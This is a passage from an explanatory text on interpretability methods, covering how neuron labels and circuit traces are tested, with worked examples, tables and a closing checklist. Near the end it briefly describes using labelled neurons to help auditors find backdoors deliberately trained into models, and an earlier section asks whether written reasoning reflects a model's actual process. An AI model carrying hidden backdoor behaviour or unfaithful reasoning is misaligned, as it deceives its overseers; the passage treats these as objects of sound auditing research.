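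Inactive units can matter too. Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude's "can't answer" features are active by default and that features for familiar people suppress them. When the model answers a question about Michael Jordan, it matters that the "can't answer" features are off, but the graph shows only active features. Similarly, a neuron with an activation of zero gets a RelP score of zero, whatever its gradient.

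Comparing two prompts can reveal such units, though the analyst has to think of the right comparison. The researchers found the suppressed features by comparing Michael Jordan with an invented "Michael Batkin". RelP can also score a neuron using the difference between its activations on two prompts. A neuron with an activation of 0 for Jordan and 5 for Batkin has a difference of −5, so it can still receive a score.

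A trace from one prompt may also not apply to others. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. Virtual weights are the same for every prompt, but many connect features that are never active together. The researchers therefore gave more weight to connections between features that are often active together. This made the important connections easier to interpret, but it can miss inhibition, because a feature that successfully suppresses another is rarely active alongside it.

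Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They chose the published examples from these successes, and say that even those explain only a small fraction of what the model does. The estimate depends on their own judgement of what counts as satisfying, and no equivalent figure exists for neuron circuits.

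## Testing whether a label or a trace is right

A label or a trace can satisfy its author and still be false, so analysts derive predictions from it and test them. The table lists five kinds of test, starting with the one that a false label passes most easily. In this invented example, a neuron responds to British spelling and promotes more of it, but an analyst has labelled it "British politics":

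| Test | What the analyst does | How the false label could pass |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting firings | Uses the label to predict where the neuron fires in new text | Most British texts in the corpus are political news |
| Writing text | Writes text that fits the label and measures the activation | An article about Parliament uses British spelling |
| Ablation | Removes the neuron and looks for worse predictions on the concept | The model gets worse at predicting "Labour" in reports from Parliament |
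| Keeping only the claimed parts | Removes everything else in the tested layers | The neuron still helps the model to choose "Labour" over "Labor" |
| Comparison with a known answer | Tries the labelling method on a model whose units are known | The method works on that model but fails on this neuron |

Predicting when a neuron will fire, or writing text that should make it fire, tests what the neuron detects. Ablating the claimed parts of the model, or keeping only those parts, tests what the model uses. A better comparison strengthens any of these tests. Here, rewriting the political reports in American spelling would expose the mistake.

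### Predicting firings on new text

*Language models can explain neurons in language models*, by Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI (2023), introduced automated scoring of neuron labels. They had GPT-4 write a label for each of the roughly 300,000 neurons in GPT-2 XL. GPT-4 then received only the label and some text, and estimated the neuron's activation at each token from 0 to 10. Each estimate was an average weighted by probability, so if GPT-4 gave 8 a probability of 70% and 6 a probability of 30%, the estimate was 7.4.

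The simulation score is the correlation between the estimated and real activations. It doesn't depend on their scale, so estimates of 0, 0, 5 and 1 get a perfect score when the real activations are 0, 0, 10 and 2. The labels tended to be too broad.

Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, audited the best of these labels. They sampled 300 of the about 1,700 neurons with a score of at least 0.8, the top 0.6%. They used GPT-3.5 to list words and phrases that fitted each label and put them into sentences. They also searched a large corpus for tokens that activated each neuron, and used GPT-3.5 to check whether these fitted the label.

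The neurons fired on 64% of the words that fitted their labels, but only 50% of the tokens they fired on fitted the labels. For example, a neuron labeled "color-related words" fired in a sentence about violet and pink, but not on "magenta", and it also fired in a sentence about someone opening a bakery. Huang and colleagues call the 64% precision and the 50% recall because they treat the label as a prediction about the neuron. The terms are swapped in the study of CLIP's Trump neuron because there the neuron is the detector.

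The audit counted any activation above zero as a firing. This was a strict rule, because GPT-2's neurons often have small positive activations that hardly affect the model. A higher threshold might have excluded some of the tokens that didn't fit.

Among these 300 neurons, the simulation score barely correlated with accuracy in the audit (−0.1). This may be partly because all the scores were between 0.8 and 1, which leaves little variation to compare. But Huang and colleagues show that a false label can also easily get a perfect score. Suppose a neuron fires only on "2000" and its label is "the years 2000 and 2001". Bills and colleagues scored each label on ten excerpts, five with the strongest activations and five chosen at random. The five strongest all contain "2000", so the label predicts them correctly. The mistake can show up only if at least one of the five random excerpts contains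 "2001". If one excerpt in a thousand contains it, the chance that the sample includes one is 1 − 0.999⁵, or about 0.5%.

These results are dated because they describe an early labelling system and an old model. But the weakness in the score still matters, because it comes from the choice of excerpts and would affect labels from any source.

The next large effort was *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (2024), by Choi, Huang and colleagues at the research lab Transluce. They labelled both poles of all 458,752 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for about five cents per neuron. A language model wrote 25 candidate labels for each pole. A second model, which the researchers had trained to simulate neurons, scored the candidates on the 20 excerpts from new text that produced the strongest responses and on five random excerpts.

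Trying many candidate labels helps because their quality varies widely. For one neuron in the last layer, a vague description of technical or official terms scored 0.01, while a list of word fragments such as "stab", "LAB" and "CAB" scored 0.86. The final labels averaged 0.61, compared with 0.55 for labels that people wrote for a subset of the neurons. Some of this lead may be due to selection, because the system kept the candidate with the best simulation score.

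Four fifths of the excerpts still come from the top of each neuron's range, so a label can score well without describing any of the lower activations. Choi and colleagues note that neurons sometimes matter to a prediction at activations outside the range their labels describe. The labels also cover only what makes a neuron fire. Shone and Dunlap's description of the "John" neuron comes from this database and doesn't mention the name.

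Simulating every token is expensive. Two cheaper tests, detection and fuzzing, need only simple judgements from a language model. In detection, the model uses the label to pick out the excerpts that fire the unit. In fuzzing, it sees excerpts with some tokens marked and judges whether those tokens fired the unit. EleutherAI estimated that its system could label 1.5 million dictionary features of GPT-2 for $1,300, compared with about $200,000 for earlier methods.

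Detection results depend heavily on the comparison text, and the 95% accuracy that Tigges and colleagues report is for random text. In November 2026, Neuronpedia's *The Residual Stream* announced data on 8.6 million neurons from nine models and 1.3 million explanations from its users. Many analysts will therefore work with labels that other people or models have written.

### Writing text that fits the label

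A corpus may contain very few texts that could prove a label wrong, but an analyst can write them. To test the label "the years 2000 and 2001", the analyst would put "2001" in half of the sentences. The neuron would not activate on any of those sentences, which would show that the label is wrong. Huang and colleagues used this method for the half of their audit that produced the 64% figure.

Testing a neuron only on texts that fit its label can show that the label is too broad, but not that it is too narrow. If a neuron responds to every kind of sport and its label is "tennis", it will still fire on every sentence about tennis. Even a very strong activation doesn't rule this out, since tennis may be the sport it responds to most. The analyst therefore also needs near misses, which are texts that almost fit the label. For "tennis", these might be about badminton, football and chess.

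Near misses can also separate two properties that usually occur together. For the neuron labelled "British politics", the analyst could write one passage about Parliament and one about baking, each in both British and American spelling. If the neuron fires only on the two versions in British spelling, it responds to the spelling.

A language model that writes the test sentences may give them all a similar style or opening, and the neuron could be responding to that. Sentences that the same model writes for unrelated labels are a good control. If these also activate the neuron, the concept named by the label isn't the reason for its response.

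### Selective neurons that the model doesn't need

A neuron can respond reliably to a concept without helping the model use it. Griffiths and Musolesi (2026), in *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models*, found evidence of this with semantic roles, which describe who did what to whom, when, where and how. In "The dog took a long walk in the park", the dog is the Agent and the park is the Location.

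They trained four small language models on Wikipedia articles and looked for neurons whose activations distinguished the roles. They then set the weights of one role's neurons to zero, trained the model to answer questions about roles, and measured how well it did on questions about that role. The columns show the size of each model without its token vectors, and the entries are changes in score in percentage points:

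| Neurons removed | 0.4 million | 3.2 million | 18.9 million | 56.7 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | −2.9 | −1.9 | +1.9 | +14.4 |
| Time | −2.4 | −4.9 | −2.4 | −4.9 |
| Location | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Manner | +3.8 | 0 | 0 | +3.8 |

Removing the Agent neurons made the two smaller models worse at identifying Agents and the two larger models better. The neurons were selective for Agents in every model, so an analyst who relied on selectivity alone would have reached the wrong conclusion about the larger models. Griffiths and Musolesi suggest that larger models develop redundant or conflicting representations, and that removing these neurons reduced the conflict.

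The individual numbers are not very reliable because each comes from a single training run. The scores also appear to be based on about 104 Agent questions and 41 Time questions. If so, a change of 2.4 points for Time is a single question, and the apparent importance of the Time neurons at every size depends on one or two questions per model. Even the largest model scored only 9.6% on Agent questions before the removal and only 24.0% after it.

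The trend for Agent neurons is better supported. It also appeared in GPT-2 and Pythia models with up to 410 million parameters, where Griffiths and Musolesi used five runs and compared the results with those for random neurons. However, they removed the neurons before the final round of training, so the models could learn to do without them. A result near zero therefore doesn't mean that the original model didn't use those neurons.

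### What an ablation can and cannot confirm

Ablation can make a correct label look wrong. If several neurons do the same job, as in the group that helps Llama choose a word after "an", removing one may change nothing.

A false label can also pass, because removing almost any influential neuron makes predictions worse. The increase in error supports the label only if it is clearly greater on texts that contain the concept than on other texts. Suppose removing a neuron labeled "French" raises the prediction error by 0.30 on French text and by 0.28 on English text. The effect is nearly the same in both languages, so the label explains almost none of it.

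Swapping an activation is usually more informative than removing it, because it tests whether the label predicts a particular change. Huang and colleagues designed such a test for neurons with labels like "years". The analyst gives the model the prompt "The year after 2023 is", but replaces the neuron's activation with the one it has when "college" stands in place of "2023". If the neuron carries the information that the word is a year, the model should stop answering "2024".

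They found no evidence that the neurons they audited carried the concepts in their labels. But this test is hard for a single neuron to pass, since the rest of the residual stream still represents 2023. A neuron that represents a concept together with ten others would fail even if its label were correct. Swapping a whole group at once avoids this problem, as in the experiment that replaced "Texas" with "California" and produced "Sacramento".

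### Concepts shared with written reasoning

Many language models can write out their reasoning before they answer, but this text may not accurately trace how they reached the answer. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) tested whether the concepts behind a direct answer are also active after written reasoning, and whether they affect the answer.

They ran five Llama, Gemma and Qwen models on four sets of questions, once with written reasoning and once without, and used only the questions where both answers agreed. A sparse autoencoder identified the dictionary features that were active at the answer position in each run. The researchers then subtracted the features common to both runs from the residual stream of the direct run and measured

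Δp = probability of the answer before removal − probability after removal.

If the probability falls from 0.8 to 0.3, Δp is 0.5.

The two runs generally shared many features, but the amount of overlap predicted Δp poorly. When the overlap was above its median, Δp was above its median 54% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Measuring only the overlap would therefore have revealed very little about which features affected the answer.

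Removing the shared features lowered the probability of the answer, most strongly in the middle to late layers. Removing an equal number of features that were active in only one run had almost no effect, even when Wang and colleagues matched the size of the change to the stream. General damage to the model is therefore unlikely to explain the drop in probability.

The researchers interpret a large Δp as evidence that the written reasoning is faithful to the model's own process, but a large Δp could have other causes. Removing the strongest features, whether shared or not, had slightly more effect than removing the shared ones, so the shared features may matter mainly because they are strong. Both runs are also about to produce the same answer, so the features they share probably include some that promote that answer. Removing those would lower the answer's probability whatever the written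 reasoning contained. In a case study, the written reasoning also omitted some shared concepts that affected the answer.

### Keeping only the claimed parts

An ablation can confirm that a group of neurons matters but can't reveal whether the analyst has missed others. Keeping only the group tests this. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, did this with a small language model that continues "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to" with "eat". They calculated

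faithfulness = P(eat) with only the circuit kept / P(eat) in the full model

completeness = P(eat) with only the circuit removed / P(eat) in the full model.

Unlike in the study of verb agreement, the researchers set the removed neurons to zero and subtracted no baseline. The full model gives "eat" a probability of 0.98. A circuit of 11 neurons had a faithfulness of 0.95 and a completeness of 0.2, so the probability was about 0.93 with only these neurons and about 0.20 without them.

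A false trace can pass this test, partly because the researchers added neurons to the circuit until it scored well on this prompt. A good score on the same prompt is therefore partly guaranteed. They repeated the search on 15 other prompts, and 14 of them needed at most 50 neurons to reach a faithfulness of 0.95, with a median of 12. This is good evidence that small circuits are common in the model. But each prompt got its own circuit, so the result doesn't show that the circuit for one prompt works on another.

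The test's score also doesn't depend on the labels, so swapping the names "hunger" and "verb" in the diagram would leave it unchanged. Labels need a separate test, and Korznikov and colleagues ran one on the neuron they had associated with hunger. When they set its activation to −5 times its usual value, "eat", "eating" and "ate" became much less likely, and unrelated verbs such as "spin" and "wonder" became more likely.

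### A model whose units are known

In an ordinary language model, nobody can look up the right label or circuit. One solution is to create test cases with known answers. Bills and colleagues wrote neuron puzzles, artificial neurons with known descriptions, but these test only the labelling step. Korznikov and colleagues built the Sparse Transformer, a real language model, so that its units would be known in advance.

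The model has five layers and was trained on short children's stories. Each MLP layer has 8,192 neurons, 32 times the dimension of the residual stream. At each token, only the eight most active neurons keep their activations, and the rest output zero. The layer's output is therefore a sum of at most eight known write vectors, the kind of structure sparse autoencoders and transcoders are designed to find.

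This design settles which units the layer uses, but not whether each unit has a describable job. To measure that, GPT-4o-mini labelled 100 random neurons from their strongest excerpts and then used each label to classify 20 new excerpts, half of which fired the neuron:

| Model | Accuracy of the labels |
|---|---|
| Sparse Transformer | 86.6% |
| Ordinary model with as many neurons | 66.7% |
| Ordinary model with the same prediction error | 60.5% |
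| Guessing | 50% |

The comparison with an equally wide model suggests that the difference comes from the limit on active neurons rather than the total number of neurons. Much larger ordinary models may not score as low. Tigges and colleagues found far more predictable neurons in Qwen3.6, though with a different test.

Korznikov and colleagues then trained a sparse autoencoder and a transcoder on one layer and checked whether the two methods recovered the layer's write vectors. They gave both methods the correct number of features and the correct number of active features per token. For each true write vector, they found the most similar learned direction. The average cosine was 0.709 for the transcoder (an angle of about 45 degrees) and 0.465 for the autoencoder (about 62 degrees), so even the transcoder's directions were far from the true ones. Random directions would give an average cosine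 of about 0.24.

The autoencoder nevertheless reconstructed the layer's output with an error of only 3.8%. A dictionary can therefore pass the usual reconstruction test even when its directions differ a lot from the ones the network uses. The transcoder's error was 1%. Its structure resembles the layer's, which could give it an unfair advantage, but it still did better when the researchers changed the number of active features or the way the dictionary selected them.

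The testbed also provides evidence in the dispute about superposition. The researchers trained an ordinary layer with 1,024 neurons to imitate the sparse layer with 8,192. About 150 sparse neurons accounted for 80% of what each ordinary neuron represented. One ordinary neuron combined body parts after "own", verbs after "they", words such as "again" after "together", and expressions of time after "upon". Compression can therefore produce the arbitrary mixtures that the superposition hypothesis predicts. But it is still unclear how closely ordinary training resembles copying a larger sparse layer.

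The strongest test of a method is to try it on a model where the right answer is known, but the result applies directly only to that model. The Sparse Transformer's neurons mostly represent concrete things such as loud noises, planning verbs and the moral at the end of a story. A method that works on these could still fail on abstract reasoning or knowledge of the world. Larger models of this kind may be practical, since the researchers estimate that cutting the number of active neurons from 64 to 8 requires only about 2.3 times as many neurons in total to keep the same prediction error.

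### Random neurons, shuffled groups and random networks

A score means little without the score that a meaningless label or group would get. Huang and colleagues' audit gives a clear example. They trained linear probes to predict whether a text fitted a label, using either neurons with similar labels or random neurons from one layer. The score is F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall:

| Neurons in the probe | Neurons with similar labels | Random neurons |
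|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.29 |
| 2 | 0.64 | 0.44 |
| 4 | 0.67 | 0.54 |
| 16 | 0.73 | 0.69 |

The probe with 16 labelled neurons scores highest but provides the weakest evidence for the labels, because a probe with 16 random neurons scores almost as well.

Random neurons are a fair control only if they come from the same layers as the neurons being tested and have similar activations and write vectors. Otherwise the comparison can mislead, because removing a usually inactive neuron does little damage whatever its role. For groups of neurons, Shilov and colleagues used shuffled groups as the control.

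Researchers can test the whole procedure, including the model that writes the labels, by running it on randomly initialised networks. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) replaced the weights of Pythia models with random numbers that had the same mean and variance. They trained sparse autoencoders on the original and randomised models, had Llama 3.1 70B label 100 features from each autoencoder, and scored the labels by fuzzing.

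The features of the randomised models often scored about as well as those of the trained ones. The difference shrank as model size increased, up to 6.9 billion parameters. The scores fell almost to chance only when the researchers gave each token a new random vector every time it appeared.

A network with random weights produces similar activations each time "dog" appears, as long as the word always starts with the same vector. An autoencoder can then find a feature that fires on "dog", and that label is accurate even though the network hasn't learned anything about dogs.

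To distinguish such features from more abstract ones, Heap and colleagues calculated the entropy of each feature's activations across tokens. This entropy is zero for a feature that fires only on "dog". It rose in later layers of the trained models. It was usually lower in the randomised models, where the features didn't become more complex with depth.

High label scores are therefore weak evidence that a dictionary has found something the model learned, especially if most of its features respond to single tokens. The experiment covered only dictionary features, but the same comparison for neurons would show how much of a score comes from the text and the architecture.

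### Using labelled neurons to find harmful text

Another practical way to test labels is to use them to choose neurons for a task. Shone and Dunlap looked for neurons in open models that could detect harmful text. A Claude agent or a simple similarity search chose the neurons using the passages that activated each one most strongly, automated descriptions and J-lens readings. Unlike training a classifier, this method needs no labelled examples of harmful text.

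The chosen neurons generally detected harmful text better than searches for keywords or similar passages, which suggests that their descriptions capture more than particular words. They usually did worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples, but this is only weak evidence against the descriptions, because a trained classifier can combine many signals and learn from examples where to draw the line between harmful and harmless text.

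A neuron with a false label could still score well as a detector. Suppose a neuron labeled "bomb-making" really responds to chemistry. It will do well on a test if none of the harmless texts are about chemistry, but it will raise false alarms when students use the system for chemistry homework. The test must therefore include harmless texts on the same subjects as the harmful ones.

Shone and Dunlap also used neurons to look for behaviours that researchers had deliberately trained into models, such as backdoors, which are hidden responses to a particular trigger. The neurons helped an auditor find these behaviours. Because the researchers know which behaviour they trained, the results can also be checked against a known answer, and the models are much more like ordinary ones than the Sparse Transformer is.

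### A checklist for other people's labels and traces

1. Check what the label covers. It may describe only the strongest positive activations and leave out weaker ones, the negative pole and the write vector.
2. Find out whether the test text is new and comes from more than one source.
3. Look for near misses among the comparison texts. High accuracy against random text is easy to achieve.
4. Ask for both error rates: how often the neuron is silent on text that fits the label, and how often it fires on text that doesn't.
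5. Compare the effect of an ablation with the effect of removing similar random neurons, and with its effect on text that doesn't contain the concept. Check whether the analyst used zero or an average as the replacement.
6. For a trace, find out which parts of the model kept working during the test, and whether the same circuit works on new prompts.
7. Give more weight to interventions that produce a specific predicted output, such as the capital of a different state, than to those that only make the original answer less likely.
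8. Ask whether the method would produce equally good scores on a network with random weights.
9. Find out how many neurons or prompts the analyst tried and how they chose the published examples.
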